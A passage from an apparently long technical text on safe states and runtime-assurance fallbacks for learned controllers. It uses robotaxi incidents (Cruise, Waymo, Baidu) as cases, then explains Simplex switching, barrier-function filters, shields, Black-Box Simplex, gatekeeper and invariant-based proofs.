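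| Nuclear reactor | Shutdown | Cooling | Loss of coolant or of pumping power |

Even a car has to be fail-operational for a short while. Braking from 30 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds, and the car needs its brakes and steering throughout. Driving on at 15 metres per second to a lay-by 500 metres away takes more than half a minute, and the car's perception system must also keep working for that time.

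The longer the fallback has to operate, the more resources of its own it needs. It needs electrical power that a fault in the learned controller cannot cut off, and sensors that still work when the main ones fail. It also needs enough fuel or charge for the whole manoeuvre, so the fuel level is part of the state. An aircraft with 60 minutes of fuel, 25 minutes from the nearest usable runway, can circle for at most 35 minutes, less any required reserve. After that, circling is no longer a safe state, even if the aircraft is still flying in the same way.

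Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, chose the safe state according to what still worked in the car. A car that had lost more functions attempted a simpler manoeuvre but might stop in a worse place. According to a document that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, a car with a fault that threatened its driving would pull over to the side of the road. One that had lost part of its main driving system would slow down gradually while avoiding high-risk places such as junctions. One that had lost all of that system would stop quickly in its lane.

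### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

The same filing contains the engineering consultancy Exponent's reconstruction of a collision on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. She landed about 21 feet in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it struck her at 18.6 miles per hour. The car ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then started moving again.

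The car moved after the collision because its software chose the wrong response. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that a car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, which part of the car was struck and how hard. Just before the impact, the car's own body blocked most of the view of its lidars, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly.

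The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped because a much cruder check detected that one wheel was turning out of step with the others. This put the car into one of its degraded states, in which it was designed to stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The design assumed that the car would detect the location of the person it had hit, and that the side of the road would be safer than where it had just stopped. Both assumptions were false that evening. A proof that the pull-over keeps the car on the road and clear of every tracked object would not have protected the pedestrian, because the software was not tracking her.

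The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if a lower-risk state is available. Koopman's own rule is stricter. After a collision, the software should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, before the car moves at all.

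Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that a car in the same circumstances would remain stationary. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so road experience alone would probably not have exposed the flaw earlier.

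Koopman suspects that the designers favoured moving a car out of the way quickly because the public was angry about stranded robotaxis, which had blocked San Francisco streets that summer. But staying put can also cause harm, as it did in the city two years later.

### Cars that waited in the road

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Two filings with the state regulator give the best account of how the city's driverless taxis behaved, one by the taxis' operator and one by the city.

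Waymo (2026) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers came late, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

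*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Seven reports concerned public transport vehicles stuck behind Waymo cars, one for 41 minutes. The agency concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, but it is hard to explain the ambulance's delay that way.

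The design was sound only if confirmation came promptly, and here that assumption failed. A car can wait ten seconds at a junction without harming anyone, but one that waits half an hour blocks the road. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

A comparable event followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries, according to AP. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, that some passengers were stranded on an expressway,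 and that there were a few minor collisions. The doors opened, but GDN Online reports that some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. If the cars did stop by design, the mistake was to treat a standstill as safe on every road they were allowed to use. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second on an expressway needs around 120 metres to notice a stationary car and brake.

### Trying several fallbacks in order

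Since no single safe state suits every situation, many designs have several and an order in which to try them. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a recent example for robots of different shapes. A learned model ranks eight or sixteen candidate movements, and a fixed, deterministic check removes every candidate that breaks the robot's limits. If none is left, the robot works down a ladder of four steps:

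1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that the designers have verified in advance.
2. Recover, by reversing along its recent path to the last point at which it had an acceptable movement.
3. Replan, with more candidates and a shorter look ahead.
4. Call a human operator, who takes over by remote control.

In simulation, this system's learned model still missed 14% of collisions, down from 21% for the baseline, which is a good reason to rely on the fixed check and the ladder for the guarantee.

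Zhong and colleagues call the stop "always available" because the designers verify it for every state in which the robot may operate. They state that this holds only if the model of the robot is conservative and space that the sensors report as free is free to the confidence the sensor specifies. They exclude loads missing from the model, blind spots, and obstacles that bend or shift. These exclusions matter in practice because an overloaded robot takes longer to stop, and the pedestrian in San Francisco was lying in a blind spot.

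The robot is meant to try each step in order until one succeeds, but if a stop always succeeds, it would never reach the second step. The ladder makes more sense if the stop secures safety and the remaining steps try to get the robot back to work. Each of those steps then takes the robot out of a safe state, as the pull-over did with the Cruise car. If the robot reverses, for example, someone may have stepped into the space behind it since it came through. The reverse movement should have to pass the same check as any other command, using fresh measurements.

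The reverse order, in which a car tries for the roadside first and stops in its lane if that fails, can also be safe, but only if the car can still stop in its lane throughout the attempt. A car on its way to a lay-by must always be able to brake to a stop within the road it can see.

Zhong and colleagues also want developers to publish how often a robot reaches each step, along with its collision rate. A robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping is of little use, and stopping in a street is a hazard.

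### The trouble with a human as the last resort

Calling a human is not itself a safe state. It is a request that the machine sends from one, and it works only if

time the state holds > time until the human has acted.

In the Cruise collision, the left side of the inequality was close to zero. Remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had already begun to pull over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. Waymo's cars did wait, and in their case the right side grew.

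The wait for a remote operator can grow very suddenly. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, waits are short. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an operator. Cars stuck in the queue also obstruct other cars, which may then send requests of their own. Average demand is a poor guide to the staffing needed on a day like this, because the cars are most likely to need human help when everyone else does too.

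The same bottleneck affected the people trying to get the cars moved. On the evening of the power cut, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders that lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total. According to SFMTA, they spent most of that time on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

### Landing without a pilot

In the air, there may be no time for a human to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fallback removed the immediate danger, but the aircraft was still flying and using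 fuel, and someone still had to land it.

Emergency autoland can land an aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. In September 2026 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland for another aircraft, a single-engine turboprop (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*). The system selects an airport, flies there, informs air traffic control and the passengers, lands and shuts down the engine. A passenger can start it by pressing one of several buttons in the cabin, which takes far less skill and information than steering a car from another city. It can also start by itself, for example when the pilot stops responding. Like other certified avionics, it follows programmed rules rather than learned ones.

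Autoland shows how much a deterministic fallback has to do when stopping immediately is impossible. The final state, an aeroplane at rest on a runway with its engine off, can be maintained almost indefinitely, but reaching it requires thrust, fuel, electrical power, working control surfaces, a known position and a suitable runway within range, possibly for half an hour or more. Autoland is designed for the loss of the pilot in an otherwise sound aircraft. The same scheme works for a learned controller that replaces the pilot only if a failure of that controller leaves everything else the fallback needs intact. This is a stricter condition because a computer fault might also disable the navigation system, which a pilot's fainting usually would not.

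### Questions to ask of a proposed safe state

The fallback must be able to reach its safe state from every permitted state. The assessor should look for the worst places that the operating domain allows, such as a long bridge without a hard shoulder or, for a drone, the middle of a lake. If the fallback can't reach its safe state from there, the engineer has to add another safe state or remove the place from the domain. Conditions can also change after a vehicle sets out within its domain. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that in November 2026 several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused the service, which keeps new passengers off the road, but every car already out still needs a safe state it can reach.

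A driverless car can remain safely at a standstill only while its battery lasts, because its computers and sensors keep using power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. A car with 15 kilowatt-hours left and a constant drain of 3 kilowatts has five hours. It should drive to a charger, or at least to the kerb, while it still has enough charge, so the system should monitor the charge even when the car isn't moving.

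A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking. Constraints can prevent some of this by ruling out stops on level crossings or in front of fire stations while the car can still choose where to stop. When it can't choose, someone has to be able to move it quickly. At the substation fire in San Francisco, firefighters did this themselves, which took time from their other duties.

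**What if many units enter the safe state at once?** Five cars stopped at the same junction may block traffic that could get past one. According to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis blocked others during the December power cut, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, as a proof about one car's fallback does. Engineers can at least simulate the whole fleet triggering its fallback at the busiest hour, with the remote staff overloaded. SFMTA wants California to go further and require operators to write emergency plans scaled to their fleet size, then test them in joint exercises with the city, on the road if necessary.

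## Choosing how the fallback takes over

A fallback that can reach a safe state still needs a rule for intervening. The fallback can replace the learned controller's command, adjust it, remove actions from the list the controller chooses from, or keep a checked escape plan in reserve. These methods share a task described by Hobbs and colleagues, in which a small program receives the plant's state and the learned controller's proposed command at every step, then issues a command as close to the proposed one as safety allows. The methods differ in what the engineer must prove beforehand, what the computer must calculate during operation, and how much they reduce performance.

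A car approaching a stationary lorry illustrates the first two methods. It travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 33 metres to stop.

### Switching between two controllers

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor predicts the state x′ that the learned controller's command would produce at the next step. If x′ is in the recoverable set, the monitor passes the command on. If not, it issues the fallback's command.

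With ten decisions a second, the car covers two metres between decisions. If the learned driver holds its speed, the monitor does nothing until the car is about 35 metres from the lorry. Driving another two metres would leave too little room to stop, so the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

Either choice keeps the car in the recoverable set, which is invariant under the fallback. The monitor can therefore safely use the fallback whenever its prediction arrives late or not at all. Before deployment, the engineer has to verify the fallback, the recoverable set and the program that predicts and switches.

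When a plant's recoverable set is too complicated to compute in advance, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback from x′ and accept the command if the simulated run reaches a safe state without breaking a constraint. The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system simulates one manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation adapts more easily to new surroundings because the monitor needs new data but not a new recoverable set. However, the predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

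Switching between the learned controller and the fallback is abrupt. A car that intervenes only with full braking is unpleasant to ride in, and rapid switching back and forth wears out actuators unless the monitor waits before returning control.

Performance also suffers if the proven recoverable set is smaller than the real one, because the monitor then intervenes when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce these unnecessary interventions by enlarging the set during operation. In their simulations, a conventional path-following program, rather than a learned controller, drove a racing car. Whenever the car was about to leave the proven set, the system tried to prove that the fallback could also handle the new state. If the proof succeeded, the system added that state and its neighbours to the set and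 left the path-following program in control.

On a desktop computer, the initial set took about 20 minutes to compute, each new proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching decision took about ten milliseconds. Trying to prove larger blocks of states at once cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 over seven and a half laps, but more attempts failed, and the fallback intervened 268 times instead of 123. If a proof would take too long, the system can use the fallback while it finishes the proof in the background. These figures come from a simplified car that could change speed instantly, so a realistic one would probably need more computation.

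### Changing the command as little as possible

A safety filter avoids the jolt by adjusting the command only as far as it must. It uses a function h(x) that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the car, h can be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/2a.

The filter allows this margin to shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. A command u has to satisfy

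∇h(x) · F(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin can therefore lose at most a fraction γ of its current value per second, so it never falls below zero. Engineers call h a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality.

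If the learned controller wants the command w, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − w‖² over all commands u in U that satisfy the inequality.

When the command enters the plant's equation linearly, this is a quadratic program, and standard software will find a solution if one exists.

In the car example, u is the acceleration, which is negative under braking. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a), so the inequality becomes

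u ≤ −a + aγh/v.

Sixty metres from the lorry, the car has about 27 metres to spare. If γ is 0.5 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is −2 metres per second squared, so the filter is already braking gently. If γ is 1 per second, the limit is +2, and the filter does not intervene if the driver holds a steady speed. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero and the filter allows only full braking.

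Before deployment, the engineer must prove that a suitable command always exists. For the car this is easy, because full braking satisfies the inequality wherever h is zero or more. If the engineer instead used the bare distance d as h, its rate of change would be −v whatever the brakes did at that moment, so the inequality could not be used to choose a command.

With several constraints, each inequality may have a solution while no single command satisfies them all. There may also be no solution if an unexpected disturbance pushes the plant out of the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for these cases, although a filter with a valid h doesn't otherwise need one. The filter's proof does not cover the backup's behaviour, so the engineer has to analyse it separately.

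The filter is smoother but leaves less room to manoeuvre. In Hobbs and colleagues' simulations of a vehicle approaching a wall, the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches because they began to intervene earlier.

### Removing unsafe actions from a list

Some learned controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. A shield removes the dangerous actions and lets the controller pick from the rest. Maderbacher and colleagues note that software can compute a shield from a model of the plant and a safety requirement, using methods from model checking and game theory.

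The computation starts with the set of states that break a constraint and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state in which every available action could lead to a state already in the set, until there are none left to add. The result is the losing set. Every state outside it has at least one action that is certain to keep the system outside it. In operation, the shield permits an action only if none of its possible outcomes is in the losing set.

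Suppose a warehouse robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step and then moves that number of cells. It is moving at two cells per step with four free cells between it and a shelf. If it speeds up, it moves three cells and has one left. It hasn't hit anything yet, but even if it slows down on the next step, it has to move two cells and will hit the shelf. The shield therefore removes "speed up" and keeps "slow down" and "hold speed".

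A shield that looked only one step ahead would have allowed all three. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that blocking actions that lead directly to an unsafe state is not enough, because the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier.

At run time, a shield needs little more than a table lookup. If the learned controller returns no action, the system can take any permitted one. If no permitted action is left, the plant has behaved in a way the model did not include, and the system needs an emergency action chosen in advance.

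The table's size is the main limit. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with four headings and five speeds has 200,000 states, and two such robots together have 40 billion. A coarser grid makes the table smaller, but the shield must be computed for the worst position within each cell, so it forbids more safe actions.

### Keeping a checked escape plan in reserve

It is hard to prove a fallback safe in advance when many vehicles interact or their dynamics are complicated. The Black-Box Simplex architecture checks each of the fallback's plans in operation instead. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe the following cycle:

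1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback proposes a sequence that starts with this command and continues with an escape manoeuvre.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it stays within the constraints and ends in a condition that can safely continue for ever, the monitor stores it in place of the old sequence. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it from the list. When only one command is left, the system repeats it.

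The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a safe command sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one, so every command the system carries out is safe. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, so even the fallback can be an unverified neural network. The engineer has to verify the monitor's check, the plant model it uses and the first stored sequence. If a controller gets stuck or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old sequence. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the monitor.

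A second theorem describes when the learned controller keeps full control. The controller's commands must always leave a safe way to continue, the fallback must find one whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe sequence. If the fallback is poor, the system loses performance but stays safe.

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the method on simulated robots that had to cross to the opposite side of a circle. They cut short the optimisation in both controllers to make them unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the fallback proposed a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots moved apart safely by following the stored plan. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7. When the check also had to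 allow for sensor errors or disturbances, it took about two milliseconds for seven robots.

The other tests used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other across a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks compressed from the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu handles two aircraft at a time, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted it to larger groups. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

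| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15, the aircraft flew in a pattern something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

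These results depend on favourable conditions. A single program commanded every aircraft, and the check followed one predicted flight without allowing for wind or sensor error. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time, so a single processor simulating all 15 would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. The aircraft began almost a minute's flight from the centre of the circle. Checking longer manoeuvres would need faster code or several processors.

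### Measuring the lost performance

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies a similar idea to a vehicle that plans its path some way ahead. The program, gatekeeper, builds trajectories that follow the planned path until a switching time s, then take a backup route to a set of states where the vehicle can stay safe. It can search quickly over values of s because s is a single number. It discards any trajectory that would break a constraint and commits to the best of the rest. If none is left, the vehicle keeps following the trajectory it committed to earlier.

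The method also gives an upper limit on the performance lost in each planning window. Let L be the cost at each moment of departing from the planned path, with L = 0 when the vehicle follows it exactly. The vehicle follows the plan until s, so all of the cost comes after that. The best possible safe trajectory cannot cost less than zero, so if the window ends at time T,

lost performance ≤ the integral of L from s to T.

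If L is 1 whenever the vehicle is off its plan, the limit is the time left after the switch. With a ten-second window and a switch after seven seconds, gatekeeper loses at most three seconds compared with the best safe trajectory. The true loss may be zero, because an obstacle could force every safe trajectory off the plan for those three seconds. If the backup route and the switching time are the best available, the combined trajectory is optimal.

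The theorem applies only when gatekeeper has found a valid new trajectory. It concerns the number of departures from the plan, not how much later the vehicle will arrive or whether the plan was good.

Agrawal and Panagou tested gatekeeper on three simulated vehicles flying in formation among 24 zones that weapons could reach. They compared it with a barrier-function filter and a general optimiser that repeatedly replanned a short stretch of the path ahead.

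| Method | Total computing time | Entered a forbidden zone |
|---|---|---|
| gatekeeper | 3.61 seconds | No |
| Barrier-function filter | 9.49 seconds | Yes |
| General optimiser | 302.65 seconds | Yes |

Gatekeeper stayed about as close to the planned paths as the optimiser did. The filter deviated from them more. It slowed the leader, although the leader's path was already safe, because the leader approached the zones faster than the inequality allowed.

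The comparison shows what can happen when an engineer uses a filter without first proving that some command will always satisfy its inequalities. When no command did, the filter relaxed the inequalities by the smallest possible amount, so the guarantee no longer held. Agrawal and Panagou concede that the functions they gave the filter may not have been valid barrier functions, so the comparison does not show that filters are unsafe in general.

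Gatekeeper had its own advantage because its backup was to join the leader's path, which a separate program had computed beforehand in about 13 seconds. The vehicles could not stop, so this backup is safe only until the leader's path ends. The test also left out disturbances and collisions between the vehicles, though an earlier version of gatekeeper handles disturbances.

The safety of a stored escape plan depends on the predictions used to make it. If a pedestrian steps into a space that the monitor expected to stay empty, the plan may no longer be safe, and there may be no time to find another. The engineer has to include such movements in the constraints from the beginning, for example by assuming that a pedestrian at the kerb may walk out at any moment.

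### Verifying or repairing the learned controller itself

If engineers can prove a learned controller safe, it needs a fallback only for conditions outside the proof. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents such a proof for a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, and the controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

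The proof uses a second neural network, the certificate, which assigns a value V to each state. V is at most β at every starting point and at least α, a larger number, in every unsafe state. At each step before docking, it must fall by at least a fixed amount:

V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε.

The value starts at or below β and only falls, so the spacecraft can never enter an unsafe state. The value also can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. A verification program searches for states that break these rules, and Mandal and colleagues retrain both networks on those states until the program finds no more.

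The standard form of certificate succeeded only once in 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. An improved form, which fixes the values in the docking area and the unsafe states by hand, worked for starting positions up to three metres from the target along each axis. To reach 11 metres, Mandal and colleagues chained five controllers and certificates, each guiding the spacecraft into the region that the next one covered. This took a little over nine hours.

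Kresse and colleagues start from a controller that has failed verification. Their program, ReachECO, divides the state space into cells, and the controller takes a single action in each. The program computes every state the plant might reach and, if any are unsafe, searches for other actions that avoid them. If it finds none, it goes back a step and searches again. It changes the controller's action only in the cells where this is necessary.

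ReachECO repaired all five versions of a cruise controller for a system described by two numbers, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. Given only which states counted as collisions, it took about 19 seconds on average. Retraining with a safety requirement took longer, and none of the retrained controllers was safe in every simulated test. The repairs also raised the average performance score from 2,434 to 3,861.

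In another task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been too rare to appear in the tests, or it may be impossible, because the verification overestimates where the car can go. ReachECO cannot distinguish between these cases, but the repaired controller is formally verified in both.

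ReachECO works only on controllers with a finite number of such cells. Kresse and colleagues used a type of network that converts exactly into a logic circuit. They describe their test systems as relatively low-dimensional and call scaling up the most important challenge ahead.

The 15 simulated F-16s had 240 state variables in total, far more than either of these methods has handled. Black-Box Simplex can handle this many because it checks one escape plan from the current state, while direct verification has to cover every state the plant might reach. But a verified controller needs no such check in operation, and its designers know before deployment where it will work. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex-style monitor and verified controller for the large foundation models now entering vehicles. They propose direct proofs only for the smaller parts and interfaces that engineers can specify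 precisely.

### A paired design in industry

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, contains two complete systems. On its product page, the company describes one as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" and the other as an end-to-end AI stack, meaning a network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. The AI stack runs Alpamayo, a model that combines vision, language and action, meant to handle rare and complicated situations. NVIDIA offers the software for driver assistance, where a person must supervise, and for Level 4 autonomy, where the car needs no driver within its operating domain. DRIVE AV debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

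The pairing looks like a learned controller with a conventional fallback, but NVIDIA's product page does not include the rule for choosing between the stacks or any proof that such a rule is safe. It also does not specify the standard behind "safety-certified".

The rule matters because the same two stacks could form several of the designs above. The conventional stack could take over completely, as in Simplex, or adjust the AI's commands, as a filter does. It could also check each path the AI proposes and keep an escape route available. An assessor would need to know which of these the car does, and what happens when only one stack detects an obstacle. Certifying the conventional stack alone would not show that it can bring the car to safety from every situation the AI stack may leave it in.

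### Matching the method to the system

Hobbs and colleagues note that hardware limits on size, weight and power can favour a simple manoeuvre over an optimal one, especially on older aircraft. People also trust a recovery more readily when they understand it and it resembles what they would do themselves.

Engineers can also combine the methods. For instance, a filter can make routine corrections, and the system can switch to full braking if the filter finds no solution.

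| Kind of system | Method to consider first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few state variables and a simple way to stop, such as a car braking in its lane | Simplex with a recoverable set computed in advance | The decision is quick and the fallback is easy to prove |
| Aircraft with a few standard recovery manoeuvres over changing terrain | Simplex with a simulated fallback | New terrain needs new data, not a new proof of the set |
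| Robot that often works close to its limits and must move smoothly | Barrier-function filter, with a fallback for when it finds no solution | Corrections are gradual and no larger than necessary |
| Machine with a short list of actions and a small model, such as a lift or a robot on a grid | Shield | The computer can work out every case in advance |
| Vehicles that plan ahead under many constraints, with a fallback that is hard to prove | Black-Box Simplex or gatekeeper | The monitor checks only the current escape plan |
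| Small network controlling a plant with about two to four state variables | Direct verification or repair, with a fallback for conditions outside the proof | Current tools can handle systems of this size |
| Large end-to-end driving model | Simplex or a checked escape plan | Direct proof of the model is out of reach |

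## Proving that the fallback is safe

Every way of taking over from a learned controller relies on the claim that the fallback can keep the plant within its constraints from a given state onwards. Simulation can't establish this, because there are infinitely many states and the claim has no time limit. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) ran a million simulations of a small drone flying past an obstacle and found only seven collisions. A few thousand runs would probably have shown none. A proof has to cover every state at once, and engineers usually do this by finding an invariant.

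### Proof by invariant

Hobbs and colleagues work through a simple case, a vehicle heading for a wall. The wall is at position 0 and the vehicle at a negative position x, moving towards the wall at velocity v. The controller chooses the acceleration u, which can be anything from −1 to 1, here in metres per second squared. The motion follows

ẋ = v, v̇ = u,

and the constraint is x ≤ 0.

The fallback brakes fully, with u = −1, until the vehicle stops. The distance left is −x and the braking rate is 1, so the earlier stopping-distance condition for a car becomes

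h = −2x − v² ≥ 0.

A vehicle that is standing still or moving away is recoverable from any position short of the wall.

At x = −8 and a speed of 4, h is zero, and the vehicle stops exactly at the wall after four seconds. At a speed of 5, h is −9, and the vehicle covers the eight metres in two seconds and hits the wall at a speed of 3.

To prove that this works from every state, the engineer calculates how fast h changes:

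ḣ = −2v − 2vu = −2v(1 + u).

Under full braking, u is −1 and the rate of change of h is zero, so h keeps the value it had when braking began. At the wall, x is 0, so h equals −v². A vehicle that began braking with h at zero or more can therefore touch the wall only at a speed of zero. If h was −9 when braking began, the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of 3, because −v² = −9.

A proof of this kind has to show that the set contains every state in which the fallback may take over, that it lies inside the allowable set, and that the plant can't leave it. Hobbs and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem for the last part. If the functions involved are smooth enough, it suffices to check that h isn't falling at the edge of the set, where h = 0, so the engineer doesn't have to predict where the plant will be later.

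In the wall example, h stays constant under full braking, so a vehicle that starts on the edge of the safe set stays on the edge and has no margin for error. If the brakes deliver 0.9 instead of 1, the vehicle that starts at −8 with a speed of 4 hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. The algebra is still correct, but it assumes the full 1.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The stopping distance gives the invariant for the wall directly. For most plants, the engineer has to look for a suitable function. A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the plant moves. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way. Because V never rises, a plant that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c, so the set of states where V ≤ c is invariant for any c. If V always falls, the plant also settles at the target, which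 is more than safety requires.

A barrier certificate proves that the plant stays safe without proving that it settles. It is a function B that is zero or more at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising as the plant moves wherever B equals zero. The plant therefore can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. This suits an aircraft in a holding circle, which never comes to rest. *BarrierBench* (2025) compares barrier certificates to the inductive invariants used in program verification, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves. Like those invariants, barrier certificates hold for unlimited time.

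### A proof that misses a premise

Hobbs and colleagues' next example has the same equations of motion but a different task. The position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, and the fallback uses the command u = −x − v, which acts like a spring and a damper pulling the vehicle back to the origin. They propose the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Substituting the equations of motion gives

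V̇ = 2.4xv + 0.2(v² + xu) + 2.2vu = −0.2x² − 2v².

This is negative everywhere except at the origin, so V falls. In the set V ≤ 1, x is at most 0.92 and v is at most 0.96, so the set fits inside the allowed box and the proof appears complete.

However, the acceleration still can't exceed 1 in either direction. The tutorial states that the command respects this limit throughout the box, but at the corner where x and v are both 1, the command is −2. That corner lies outside the set V ≤ 1, but the same problem occurs on the edge of the set. At x = 0.60 and v = 0.66, V is 1 and the command is about −1.27. In general, the largest command on the curve V = c is

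√(2.1c/1.31) ≈ 1.27√c,

which stays within the limit only if c is at most about 0.62. The calculation of V̇ therefore proves a smaller set invariant, with 62% of the area.

The tutorial also suggests clamping the command, so that the actuator delivers −1 whenever the formula asks for less. This changes the equations of motion, so the engineer has to calculate V̇ again. Where x + v is more than 1, the result is

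V̇ = v(2.4x + 0.2v − 2.2) − 0.2x.

In that part of the set, x and v are both positive. The sum 2.4x + 0.2v never exceeds √4.8, or about 2.191, so the bracket is negative and V falls. By symmetry, V also falls on the opposite side. The set V ≤ 1 is therefore invariant, but the original argument did not prove it.

With weaker actuators, limited to 0.5, the conclusion would have been false too, because V would rise at x = 0.60 and v = 0.66, and the vehicle would leave the set. The mistake is easy to miss because every line of the original calculation is correct. An assessor can catch it by requiring a separate proof that the command stays within its limits.

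### Searching for a certificate and checking it

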